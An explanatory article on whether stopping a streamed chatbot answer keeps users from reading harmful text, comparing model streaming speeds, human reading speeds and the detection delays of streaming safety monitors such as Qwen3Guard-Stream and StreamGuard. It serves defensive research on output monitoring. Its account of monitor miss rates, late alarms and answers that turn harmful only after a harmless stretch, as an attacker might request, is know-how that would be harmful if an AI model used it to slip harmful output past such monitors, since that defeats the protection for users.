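# Does cutting off a streamed AI response keep readers from seeing it?

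## How a streamed answer reaches the screen, and how fast

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually display an answer while the language model is still writing it, which is called streaming. Streaming spares users a long wait, but it also puts the first sentences on the screen before anyone can judge the whole answer. Some services therefore run a monitor, a program that checks the answer as it grows and raises an alarm if the text turns harmful, so that the service can cut the answer off. By then the harmful passage has begun and part of it may already be on the screen, though the reader may not have read all of that part yet.

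Suppose a user asks a chatbot about cleaning products. Two sentences of ordinary safety advice appear, and the third starts to explain how to produce a poisonous gas. One second later, a short notice replaces the whole answer. A person reading at a normal pace gets through about four words in that second, while a current chatbot can add 35 to 60 words to the screen. The user may have seen the name of a chemical or may still have been reading the first sentence. Which is likelier depends on how the words reached the screen and how quickly.

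### From the model to the screen

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses that text to compute the next. The rest of the answer does not exist yet, so a monitor can inspect only what the model has already written.

All this happens on the provider's servers, which then turn the tokens back into text, pack it into small messages and send them over a connection that stays open until the answer ends. If another company's product uses the model, such as a shop's help assistant, the messages also pass through that company's server. Code in the browser or phone app unpacks each message and adds its text to the page.

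A monitor can sit at several points on this route, and its position limits what an alarm can achieve. A monitor in the stream itself, on the server, holds back all text until it has approved it. A monitor beside the stream reads a copy while the original travels on, so some harmful text is probably already on the screen when the alarm comes. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the harm onset (the point where the harmful text begins) and the alarm. A service can also check the text in the browser just before display, but by then the text is out of the provider's control, and a user who knows the browser's developer tools can read the incoming messages even if the page doesn't display them.

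Developers can notice whether a content filter is a gate, which holds text until it has been checked, or a monitor, which checks text as it streams. Some who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud found that text arrived slowly and in big chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming library, gives a fix reported by users, which is to switch the content filter from its default mode to an asynchronous one. The default filter probably released text only in checked batches, but the asynchronous one let text through as it checked. The delays are consistent with a gate, but this explanation is an inference from users' reports, and nobody there measured the effect.

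### Stop, withdraw and hold back

"Cutting off" an answer can mean quite different things, and much of the confusion about whether it works comes from running them together.

Stopping an answer ends it but leaves on the screen whatever has already arrived. Withdrawing text removes it from the screen after it has appeared, as in the example of the cleaning products. Holding text back keeps it in a buffer on the server until the monitor has checked it. A service can combine these, for example by holding back the newest few words, stopping the answer when the monitor raises an alarm, and withdrawing a passage that got past the monitor.

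Reading speed hardly matters when a stop leaves the text already shown on the screen. The reader can spend ten minutes on that text, copy it, or paste it into another chatbot and ask for the rest. The protection a stop gives therefore depends on the exposed text, meaning the harmful text that had reached the screen by the time of the cut, whether or not anyone had read it. A stop protects nobody if the dangerous part of a recipe is a single line that is already showing, but it largely succeeds if the recipe needs twelve steps and only two have appeared.

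A reader sees the harmful words in a streamed answer only if the words appear and the reader's eyes reach them before the system removes them. The exposed text, meaning everything that appeared on the screen, can therefore be much longer than the read text, the part that the reader took in. A person who reads steadily from the top may be thirty words behind the newest line when it vanishes, while another who happens to glance at the bottom of the page sees that line immediately.

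When the service holds text back and the alarm comes in time, the harmful text never reaches the screen, so reading speed affects only whether people notice the delay. Someone waiting for the first word will notice an extra second, but someone still reading the first paragraph will not notice that the third is arriving a second late. The buffer must, however, last longer than it takes to detect and remove the harmful text. In the example, the alarm and the removal together took one second from the harm onset. If the server had held every word for slightly longer than that, the third sentence would never have appeared. If it had held them for only half a second, about half of those words would have appeared, and the service would again have had to stop the stream or withdraw text already shown.

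### Tokens per second, words per second

The speed that matters to a reader is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. *Interactivity*, a glossary entry from the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, defines this speed as the reciprocal of the time per output token, so at 50 tokens per second a new token arrives about every 20 milliseconds. A server writes answers for many people at once, so its total output can reach many thousands of tokens per second while each person receives 50. SemiAnalysis excludes the wait before the first token arrives, called the time to first token, from the streaming speed.

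For English prose a token comes to about three quarters of a word, which gives

words per second ≈ 0.75 × tokens per second.

The ratio of 0.75 words per token is a rule of thumb, but it passes a rough check. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages of 12-point Arial on its *GPT-6 Astra* page. At that ratio, each page would have about 500 words, which is roughly what such a page holds.

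An answer streamed at 50 tokens per second appears at 37.5 words per second, or 2,250 words a minute, about nine times as fast as a typical adult reads.

The ratio is lower for computer code, where brackets, indentation and invented names use up tokens without adding anything one would call a word. It is also lower for many languages other than English. The stock of tokens usually reflects the text that developers collected to build it, and a language that was scarce in that text ends up in smaller pieces. But the ratio would have to fall a long way to change the picture. At 0.4 words per token, a stream of 50 tokens per second still delivers 20 words each second, five times what a reader of English prose gets through. (With harmful code the comparison loses some of its point, since a person can copy a program and run it without reading it.)

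### Speeds in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 stream at roughly 45 to 80 tokens per second. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 45 to 49 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra across the five settings that control how much it reasons before answering. OpenAI released that model in September and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis also measured 72 to 78 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in November, and it lists 55 to 69 for Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger Anthropic model released in September.

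These numbers change over time. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* listed GPT-6 Astra at 52 tokens per second on its highest setting, while the November figure is 45. Server load or a change in the measurement method could explain a change of that size, so a difference of five or ten tokens per second between two models is too small to rely on.

Smaller models can be much faster. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a news item of May 2026, lists Google's mid-tier model at 204 tokens per second. Providers also sell speed as an extra. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second, available for Claude Opus 5.5 and in preview for Opus 5. The full 2.5 times would bring Opus 5's November speeds to about 190 tokens per second. The setting makes text arrive faster once it starts but does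 not shorten the wait for the first word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same multiple for the company's strongest generally available model, at twice the standard price.

Specialised chips are much faster. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service tier that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed as up to 750 tokens per second and up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of about 54. In February, a smaller coding model was already running at more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*.

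The table compares these speeds and gives the time each would take to deliver an answer of 300 words, or 400 tokens, once the text starts arriving. The word counts and times are calculated at 0.75 words per token.

| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Words per second | Time for 300 words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 | 45–49 | 34–37 | 8–9 s | Artificial Analysis |
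| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 55–69 | 41–52 | 6–7 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nov 2026 | 72–78 | 54–59 | 5–6 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 204 | 153 | 2 s | *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Aug 2026 | up to 750 | up to 563 | 0.5 s | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Feb 2026 | over 1,000 | over 750 | under 0.4 s | OpenAI |

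At the speeds at the top of the table, a cut can still stop most of a 300-word answer, since a monitor that takes a second to react to GPT-6 Astra lets through only about 35 words. At the speeds at the bottom, the whole answer finishes in less than a second, so the same monitor has nothing left to stop. The answer can still be withdrawn, but the reader has the complete text on the screen until then. Even the word "streaming" becomes less accurate at these speeds. A common display redraws 60 times a second, so at 1,000 tokens per second each redraw adds about a dozen words, and an ordinary paragraph is complete within a few redraws.

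A faster stream also has more tokens in transit, and stopping the model does not recall them. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from the server to the browser, a stream of 50 tokens per second has two or three tokens in transit at any moment, and a stream of 1,000 tokens per second has 50.

Few people currently see text at such speeds in a chat window. OpenAI opened Ultrafast to a select group of business customers, and Codex-Spark to Pro subscribers for programming. There is little reason to think this will last. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay about the technology of 2025, describes a demonstration at 1,500 tokens per second and lists ways to go faster, including shorter reasoning, smaller distilled models and chips with the model's weights wired in. The essay's suggestion that a program which took 1.5 seconds to generate could one day take 10 milliseconds is speculation.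 Its weaker claim, that current speeds are nowhere near a physical limit, is easier to accept, and is enough to make any protection that relies on slow streaming look temporary.

### Why the screen keeps a different pace

None of these figures is quite the speed at which words appear on a reader's screen, partly because of how output speed is measured. Artificial Analysis' *LLM API Providers Leaderboard* uses an older definition, which counts only the time after the first chunk of text arrives. Its *Comparison of Models* uses a newer one, which divides the output tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token. If a 500-token answer starts after one second and then arrives at 50 tokens per second, it takes 11 seconds in all, and its speed under the newer definition is about 45 tokens per second. Figures that use the newer definition therefore somewhat understate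 how fast text arrives once it has started, which is the speed that matters for exposure.

Text also arrives in batches. A server may bundle several tokens into a message, a busy network may deliver several messages together, and a filter may release text one batch at a time. If a service sends 100 tokens at once from a model that writes 50 per second, the reader sees nothing new for two seconds, then 75 words at once. The average speed is the same, but a harmful sentence inside a batch appears all at once, so a cutoff can't stop it partway. The service can still withhold the whole sentence if its batch is on the server when the alarm comes.

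Many applications smooth out text that arrives in chunks, because a page that jumps is unpleasant to read. For slow Azure streams, AI SDK recommends a function called smoothStream, which takes the incoming chunks and passes the words on one at a time. An application can do this on its server or in the browser. In either place, the smoother sets the pace on the screen whenever the model writes faster than the smoother releases words.

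Smoothing is done only for the reader's comfort, but it also has a safety benefit. If a model writes 150 words per second and the smoother releases 40, then after two seconds 300 words have arrived and 80 are visible. The other 220 wait in a queue, and an application built to do so can discard them unseen if the alarm comes at that moment. If the alarm only stops the model, the smoother will keep emptying the queue, and the reader will see new words for another five and a half seconds. A queue in the browser is also a weaker protection than a buffer on the server, because the text has already reached the user's machine.

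The last difference, and the one users notice most, is the wait while a model reasons before answering. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning first, and the service hides this text or shows only a summary, so a model can be writing at full speed while the screen shows nothing. Artificial Analysis therefore reports a time to first answer token, which includes the time spent "thinking". For GPT-6 Astra, it measured 3 seconds at the lowest effort setting, 6 at the default and 200 at the highest, all with nearly the same output speed. For Claude Opus 5, the range was narrower, from 3 seconds to 23. Its *LLM Leaderboard* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant at 2 seconds and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 145.

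The wait before text appears may affect whether users are watching when it does, though it doesn't give them more time to read harmful text. Most users are probably still watching the page after three seconds, but after three minutes many will have turned to something else. A harmful passage that appears and is removed within a second or two may then go unread. If stopping the response leaves the passage on the screen, it will still be there when they return.

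## How fast people read, skim and glance

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of silent reading with a total of 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction. This normal pace is about four words, or 5.3 tokens, per second.

### Ordinary reading

The studies in Brysbaert's review date from 1901 to 2019. In all of them, healthy adults read connected text in their native language with the whole text in view. Most were university students. Nearly all the experimenters asked easy questions afterwards, so participants could not just rush through the text.

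Textbooks often give 300 words per minute instead. Brysbaert traces that number partly to a much-copied table of ten skilled readers, who were probably undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For most adults it is close to the upper limit, since they read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute, or three to five words per second. They read novels a little faster, at 260 on average, and the shorter words in novels seem to account for the difference. Brysbaert offers a correction for this:

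expected words per minute = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters,

where 4.6 letters is the average word length in English non-fiction. The formula did well on the easy passages of an experiment from 1978, predicting 261 words per minute where participants managed 262. It was less accurate for the difficult passages, predicting 203 where participants managed 182. Hard text apparently costs more time than its long words alone would suggest.

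Chatbot prose is probably somewhat slow to read too. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 496 human-written articles, keeping the information but choosing its own wording. They used a second model to predict how long a reader would look at each word, rather than testing readers on these texts. That model was trained on eye-tracking records of people reading newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopedia entries. The rewrites were shorter and had a slightly lower predicted reading time in total, but they used longer and rarer words and had a higher predicted time per word. These predictions agree in direction with Brysbaert's formula.

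Everyday reading is probably also slower than laboratory reading. In one study that Brysbaert describes, students finished a textbook chapter in 34 minutes under observation, while students at home reported needing 69. In records from a Russian e-book app, 8,000 users averaged 150 words per minute, equivalent to about 187 in English because Russian uses fewer words to say the same thing. People's minds also wander as they read. When experimenters interrupted to ask, readers reported stray thoughts during more than a third of the sentences.

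Many people also use chatbots in a second language. Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read half a novel in each language and were 17 percent slower in English. Japanese students who had studied English for at least six years read easy passages at 139 words per minute if they understood them well, and at 61 if they did not. *The Effect of Different Text Presentation Formats on Eye Movement Metrics in Reading* (Sharmin, Špakov and Räihä, 2012) reports speeds of 128 to 156 words per minute for 16 Finnish students of English translation, who read short texts about climate change at their own pace.

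Reading to remember is slower still. In another experiment in Brysbaert's review, participants read texts at 189 words per minute but studied matched texts at 54, which is less than one word per second. A user who hopes to follow dangerous instructions later, after they may have vanished from the screen, has to memorise them at something like the studying pace or take a screenshot, in which case reading speed doesn't matter.

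For the average user, then, four words per second is more likely to be too high than too low. A service would need a different figure to estimate how much its fastest readers could take in.

### Skimming

People in a hurry can read every word less carefully, or they can skip words. Most measurements of fast reading are of people trying not to skip. In 1901 the psychologist Edmund Huey timed 20 students reading pages of a novel. They read 321 to 355 words per minute in their usual way, and 493 when Huey asked them to go as fast as they could while still following the story. In the 1970s two researchers looking for fast readers found six students who read a long text at more than 450 words per minute and understood it as well as six average readers did.

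In 1992, Rubin and Turano showed middle-aged adults paragraphs of about 100 words for shorter and shorter times, and accepted a speed only if the reader could still answer three of four questions. The median was 790 words per minute, and the fastest participant reached 1,652, the highest speed the equipment allowed. When the words appeared one after another in the same place, so that readers didn't have to move their eyes, six of nine participants reached that maximum. The website Education Progress later cited a lower ceiling of about 800 words per minute for this kind of display.

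Readers cannot keep up such speeds for long. In a test that lasted more than 20 minutes, participants read a chapter of a George Orwell novel one flashed word at a time and could pause when the words came too fast. They ended up reading about 200 words per minute and understood less than people who had the book. But an answer that disappears after a second or two requires fast reading only for that long, so the short-term figures apply here.

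Ronald Carver, a reading researcher, presented 100-word passages at rates from about 80 to 500 words per minute and found that people understood less as the rate rose. When Carver multiplied the share understood by the speed, the amount of meaning taken in per minute peaked at about 300 words per minute. If that is right, someone who reads a harmful passage at 500 words per minute covers more of it before the cut than someone reading at 300, but understands no more of its content. Other researchers have found different peaks, at least for listening, so the exact number deserves little weight.

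Carver also proposed that people have five reading "gears", among them skimming for ideas at 450 words per minute and scanning for a particular word at 650. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate gears, apart from a difference between reading and scanning. Carver's two speeds are still useful as rough reference points.

The table sets them beside the other speeds from Brysbaert's review. The last row gives a typical chatbot for comparison.

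| Activity | Words per minute | Words per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a text to remember it | 54 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Reading non-fiction, most adults | 175–300 | 2.9–5.0 | 3.9–6.7 |
| Reading non-fiction, average | 238 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Skimming, according to Carver | 450 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Scanning for a word, according to Carver | 650 | 10.8 | 14 |
| Short paragraphs at top speed, median | 790 | 13.2 | 18 |
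| Short paragraphs at top speed, fastest person | 1,652 | 27.5 | 37 |
| A chatbot streaming an answer | 2,250 | 37.5 | 50 |

Even the fastest reader in Rubin and Turano's experiment would fall behind an ordinary chatbot, and nobody can read a current chatbot's response word for word as it streams.

Skipping, by contrast, has no obvious speed limit. Brysbaert gives the example of a Dutch newspaper, which holds about 40,000 words. Someone who finishes with it in half an hour has "read" 1,333 words per minute, but has looked at only a small part of it. The reader's eyes still pick up words at roughly the usual rate, but those words are further apart in the text.

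Skimmers mostly get the gist. *So much to read, so little time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research on speed reading and concluded that nobody can greatly increase their speed without understanding less. It describes a champion speed reader who went through a new Harry Potter book in about 47 minutes, at over 4,200 words per minute, and then summarised it for the British press. A skimmer can produce that kind of summary. The review puts good college-educated readers at 200 to 400 words per minute. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the review, *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, the most effective speed readers are skimmers who already know the subject well.

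That last observation is a problem for anyone who relies on cutting a response off quickly. In the cleaning products example, a casual skimmer might learn that two products make a poisonous gas together but miss the quantities. An expert who already knows most of a procedure and needs only one missing temperature or ingredient can skip everything else and look for it. They need to read far fewer words than an average reader and know roughly where on the page to find them.

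### What one glance takes in

A reader's eyes move in jumps. Between jumps they rest on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds, a pause called a fixation. According to the estimates that Brysbaert quotes, a reader sees seven or eight letters clearly during each fixation. English words average about five letters plus a space, so a reader takes in slightly more than one word at a time. At four fixations a second, that gives about 280 words per minute, close to the speeds that researchers measure.

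Readers see letters clearly only near the point where their eyes are fixed, which is one reason Rayner and colleagues doubt that anyone can learn to read whole lines or paragraphs at once. A harmful sentence can therefore appear on screen three lines below that point and remain unread. The reader may notice that text has been added without being able to tell what it says.

If the eyes are already in the right place, however, a short exposure is enough to read a short sentence. In 2015 Perrin, Paillé and Baccino flashed short French sentences such as "all dogs are animals" at 45 young adults and asked them to repeat each one aloud. They shortened the exposure until the person could no longer repeat the sentence. The slowest participant needed 115 milliseconds and the fastest needed 15, about the time a common screen takes to redraw once.

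Four words in 15 milliseconds works out to 16,000 words per minute, but nobody reads that fast. The visual impression of the sentence briefly outlasts the sentence, and the reader keeps processing it after the screen goes blank. Brysbaert thinks this works only if the whole message fits into short-term memory at once, which limits it to three or four pieces of information. The sentences were also simple and fairly predictable, and the participants knew that one was coming. The advantage disappears quickly with length. At the median speed for Rubin and Turano's paragraphs, 100 words took between seven and eight seconds.

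If a reader is already looking at a short phrase, a service cannot realistically remove it quickly enough to keep them from reading it. A reader may need only a tenth of a second to take in an insult, a name or a telephone number. Removal is more likely to protect the reader from a passage of instructions, because every further word or two takes another quarter of a second to read.

### Text that grows while people read it

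The speeds so far come from text that stood still or appeared all at once, and Brysbaert excluded studies of moving text. A streamed answer grows at the bottom, and it is not obvious whether readers follow the newest words or work through the older ones.

The closest experiment is on print interpreting, in which a typist transcribes speech so that someone hard of hearing can follow it. Sharmin, Špakov and Räihä (2015), in *Dynamic Text Presentation in Print Interpreting*, recorded the eye movements of 20 people with normal hearing as text appeared on a screen, either letter by letter or word by word. When it appeared letter by letter, their eyes followed it so closely that the movements no longer divided into the usual fixations and jumps. When the typist paused, people tended to look back. They reread 31 percent of the words when text appeared letter by letter and 52 percent when it appeared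 word by word, where the pauses were longer. Some instead stared at the last word or at the empty space where the next one would appear. Ten hard-of-hearing participants in a follow-up behaved similarly.

The participants stayed at the newest word because they had finished everything before it. The texts grew by only 160 and 186 words in four and a half minutes, or 36 to 41 words per minute, and the participants could read about six times as fast as the typists wrote. A chatbot adds about as many words in a second as these typists added in a minute, so its readers have no reason to wait for new words.

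Research on live subtitles supports the idea that where people look depends on whether they read faster than the text appears. *Effects of Text Chunking on Subtitling* (Rajendran, Duchowski and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier European test with a BBC news clip, in which subtitles appeared either word by word or in complete blocks. Viewers spent 88 percent of their time looking at the subtitles when they appeared word by word, and 67 percent when they appeared in blocks. Fast readers looked ahead into the gap where they expected the next word, while slow readers fell behind and had to reread words. In a chat window, nearly everyone is a slow reader in this sense, because the text appears faster than they can read it.

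In their own experiment, Rajendran and colleagues had 24 people watch a silent 49-second clip with four kinds of subtitles. Viewers switched between text and picture more often with word-by-word subtitles than when whole phrases or sentences appeared, apparently because they glanced up while waiting for the next word. They also seemed to spend more of their time on the text, but that difference was not statistically reliable. This is weak evidence that growing text attracts the eye. If it does, new text at the bottom of a streamed answer may draw some readers away from the place they had reached.

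People can look at new text without reading it. In *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 20 people dictated social media posts while a screen showed their words. They looked at the text for 39 to 56 percent of the time, and for about half of that they were following the line where new words appeared. They spent only 7 to 11 percent of the time in sustained reading, which Liang and colleagues defined as at least three fixations in a row moving forward in short steps. During the rest of their looking, their eyes jumped from place to place. These people were busy talking and already knew what the text said, so someone waiting for an answer would surely read more. But a person who looks near the newest line for a second may still not have understood it.

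Text that comes in pieces also seems harder to read. When Sharmin and colleagues showed their Finnish students passages in fragments of at most 30 characters, the students looked longer at each point than they did with full paragraphs, and when they set the pace, they also looked back more often. But each fragment replaced the last, whereas a chatbot leaves the earlier text in place. A reader who is well behind the stream is in effect reading a static page, so ordinary speeds should apply.

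### Reading from the top or at the newest line

When an answer begins, its top line is also its newest line, so every reader starts in the same place and reads any harmful words at the very beginning almost immediately. After that, the newest text quickly moves ahead of anyone reading from the top. If a harmful sentence starts at the fortieth word, a stream of 50 tokens per second reaches it after about one second, but someone reading steadily from the top takes ten.

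Some evidence suggests that people start at the top of AI-written text and give it real attention. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people in Melbourne ten search tasks each, on imitation Google pages with an AI summary above the usual links. Participants looked at the summary for 27 seconds on average and at the ten links for 15, although the links contained nearly three times as many words. That comes to 170 milliseconds per word for the summary and 34 for the links. People looked most at the top left corner of the page, and spent four times as long on the part visible without scrolling as on the part below.

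At Brysbaert's average speed, a word takes about 250 milliseconds to read. Participants spent about 170 milliseconds per word on the summaries, which would be about 350 words per minute if they had read every word once. They probably read some parts at a normal pace and skipped others. Their behaviour was much closer to reading than to the quick scan they gave the links. The study suggests that people look more closely at AI text than at a list of search results, but the summaries were complete when the page opened, so it cannot show what people do while an answer is still appearing.

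A reader can still end up at the newest line. Some people scroll down to find the conclusion before they read the explanation. A page that scrolls by itself to keep the latest text in view can move the top lines off the screen before a steady reader has finished them. The print-interpreting study by Sharmin and colleagues did not test this, because none of the text they analysed scrolled. A pause in the stream also lets readers catch up, but only if it is long. A reader 75 words behind needs about 19 seconds.

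Someone watching the newest line of a fast stream reads little of it. During one quarter-second fixation, the chatbot adds about nine words and the reader takes in one or two, perhaps a few more if they form a short, familiar phrase. In a second, the reader may pick up four or five words out of 37. These could include the name of a chemical but are very unlikely to amount to usable instructions.

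None of these researchers streamed a chatbot's answer at full speed, withdrew it without warning and asked people what they had seen. Such a test would be easy to run with an eye tracker and a few harmless answers, and it would show how often people jump from the top to the newest line. Until then, any estimate of what people see has to allow for both those who read from the top and those who jump ahead.

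## How late the monitor's alarm comes

How long a harmful sentence stays on the screen depends first on how quickly the monitor reacts. When the best research monitors catch a harmful passage, they typically raise the alarm 4 to 13 words after it begins, but they miss some harmful answers altogether. Commercial filters that run alongside the stream can be more than 150 words late.

### From a score to an alarm

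Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe a monitor that works one token at a time, which they call the Streaming Content Monitor. Each time the language model writes a token, the monitor reads the user's request and the answer so far. It then gives the new token a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the token is to contribute to a harmful answer. If the score reaches a threshold, θ, the monitor counts the token as harmful. The alarm comes at the first token where

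number of tokens so far with a score of at least θ ≥ k,

and the service chooses k.

Suppose θ is 0.5, k is 3, and the answer about cleaning products has reached its third sentence. The words "To produce the gas" might score 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. Only "gas" counts as harmful, so the stream continues. If a product name then scores 0.8 and a quantity 0.9, the count reaches three at the quantity and the alarm goes off. With k set to 1, the alarm would have gone off at "gas", before the recipe began, but that setting would also cut off a safety warning containing the word.

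Other monitors use slightly different rules. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a widely used monitor with freely available weights, raises the alarm when two tokens in a row look unsafe. Some monitors score the whole text so far, called a prefix, instead of the newest token. In every case the service sets at least one number that controls how much evidence the monitor needs before it interrupts.

The calculation itself takes little time. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small scoring program to the language model's internal calculations, which adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token. Monitors that run as separate language models take longer. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) timed several at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A chatbot that streams 50 tokens per second leaves 20 milliseconds between tokens, so both kinds can keep up.

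At 750 tokens per second, the gap between tokens shrinks to 1.3 milliseconds. A separate monitor would then fall further behind with every token, unless it ran on faster hardware or checked only some of them. The monitor in *PGuard* (AAIG, Alibaba's research group, 2026) can be set to score only every tenth token to save computation, but this delays detection by up to nine more tokens.

### Why an unfinished sentence is hard to judge

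At ordinary streaming speeds, alarms are late mainly because the monitor needs to see enough text to judge the answer. An answer that begins "Mixing these two cleaners" may continue with "is dangerous, so store them apart" or with instructions for mixing them. A monitor that waits for the end of the sentence can tell which it is, but by then the model has already written the sentence.

Harm can also build up gradually. Li, Wu and colleagues show the scores that their monitor, Kelp, gave to one answer about attacking computer systems. The scores stayed between 0.24 and 0.48 during the opening disclaimer, which described the exercise as hypothetical and defensive. They rose from 0.53 to 0.80 as the answer turned to the design of a "hypothetical experiment", and passed 0.9 when it reached concrete technical steps. A threshold of 0.5 would have cut the answer off during the design, and a threshold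 of 0.9 only after the technical steps had begun.

Every measured detection delay depends on where someone has labelled the start of the harm, and two careful people could label that answer differently. For their training data, Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then counted every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. They had tried two ways of finding the harmful words directly and thought neither gave reasonable results. The test set used for most of the timing results below marks only the first unsafe sentence. Kavumba and colleagues point out that such a sentence usually opens with neutral words, so the harm starts later than its first token.

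A monitor trained only on complete answers often misjudges partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to classify whole answers, and it wrongly flagged 7 percent of the harmless ones in their test set. When they showed it the same answers token by token, it wrongly flagged 37 percent. Their own monitor, which is the same size but was trained on labelled tokens as well as whole answers, wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless answers and missed 3 percent of the harmful ones.

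Kavumba and colleagues instead train their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict where an answer is heading. They take the beginning of an answer, have four language models write four continuations each, and use a separate safety model to score the 16 results between 0 and 1. The average becomes the value that StreamGuard learns to predict:

risk of a prefix ≈ average harm score of the answers it could turn into.

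If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the risk is 0.75. A neutral opening word such as "The" gets a low value even if the original answer turned out harmful, because most answers that begin that way are harmless. The opening of a bomb recipe gets a high value before the first instruction appears. Such a monitor can therefore raise the alarm before any harmful text appears on the screen.

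### How soon the alarm follows the harm

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) replayed 813 harmful answers from a public test set and recorded when each of three monitors first raised the alarm. The monitors were ToRA, which the researchers built for assistants that run on a person's own computer; Qwen3Guard-Stream; and SingProbe, which reads the language model's internal signals. All three worked with a very small language model of 0.6 billion parameters.

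A monitor can always react sooner if it is allowed to interrupt more harmless answers. To make the comparison fair, Zibakhsh and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5 percent of 1,703 harmless answers. They then repeated the test with a limit of 1 percent. The table converts tokens to words at the usual rate of 0.75 words per token.

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Harmful answers flagged | Median delay in tokens | Median delay in words |
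|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 5% | 83.6% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 5% | 84.7% | 7 | 5 |
| SingProbe | 5% | 71.8% | 7 | 5 |
| ToRA | 1% | 59.5% | 8.3 | 6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 1% | 61.0% | 17 | 13 |
| SingProbe | 1% | 48.5% | 12 | 9 |

With the 5 percent limit, all three monitors typically reacted within a handful of words. But ToRA never flagged 16 percent of the harmful answers, or about 133 of the 813, so its short median delay made no difference for them. With the stricter limit, ToRA missed 40 percent.

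The median is also a poor guide to the slowest alarms. With the 1 percent limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 61 percent of the harmful answers, but its first alarm fell inside the marked sentence in only 43 percent of all harmful answers. In the remaining 18 percent it came before or after that sentence, probably after in most cases because the threshold was so strict. A service that wants to hold text back long enough for the alarm to arrive needs to know how late the slow alarms are.

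The monitors' delays differ partly because Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two unsafe tokens in a row before raising an alarm, while ToRA needs only one, but training matters more. In a trial run, Zibakhsh and colleagues left out the labels marking where harm began in ToRA's training examples. ToRA still caught 85 percent of the harmful answers, but its median delay rose from 5 tokens to 25.

StreamGuard's results on the same 813 answers look better, partly because the test asks for less. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, and as late if it comes after that. They report percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of answers:

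| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 753 (92.6%) | 20 (2.5%) | 40 (4.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 731 (89.9%) | 18 (2.2%) | 64 (7.9%) |

Both monitors rarely raise the alarm late, and they miss the harm entirely two to four times as often. When a monitor does detect harm, it usually does so within the first unsafe sentence. But an alarm that counts as on time can still come after nearly the whole sentence has been sent. Sentences in the harmful answers that Li, Sheng and colleagues collected average about 20 words, which is long enough to include a name, a dose or an insult.

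The miss rates differ between the two tests because the thresholds differed as well as the monitors. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was in both tests, missed 10 percent of the 813 answers at the stricter of its two standard settings, 15 percent when Zibakhsh and colleagues limited false alarms to 5 percent, and 39 percent when they limited them to 1 percent. A monitor's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

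In 91 percent of the 813 answers, the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence of the answer. Most of these answers comply with a harmful request straight away. This is probably the easiest case for a monitor, because the request and the first words already show that the answer is unsafe.

Li, Wu and colleagues found a different pattern when they used a language model to locate the first harmful word in answers to a range of harmful requests. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25 percent of cases, and most answers began with a longer harmless stretch. The two findings are partly compatible, because a sentence marked as unsafe may contain its first harmful word near the end. Still, the timing tests are less informative about answers that stay harmless for two paragraphs and then turn harmful, which an attacker might deliberately request.

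### Alarms counted from the start of the answer

Other studies report how far into an answer the alarm comes, which is easier to measure because it doesn't require deciding where the harm begins. The Streaming Content Monitor raised its alarm 18 percent of the way through a harmful answer on average. The harmful answers in its dataset average about 416 words, so the alarm comes after about 75 words, or 100 tokens. Half of the alarms came within the first tenth of the answer, or about 42 words, and more than 80 percent came within the first 30 percent, or about 125 words.

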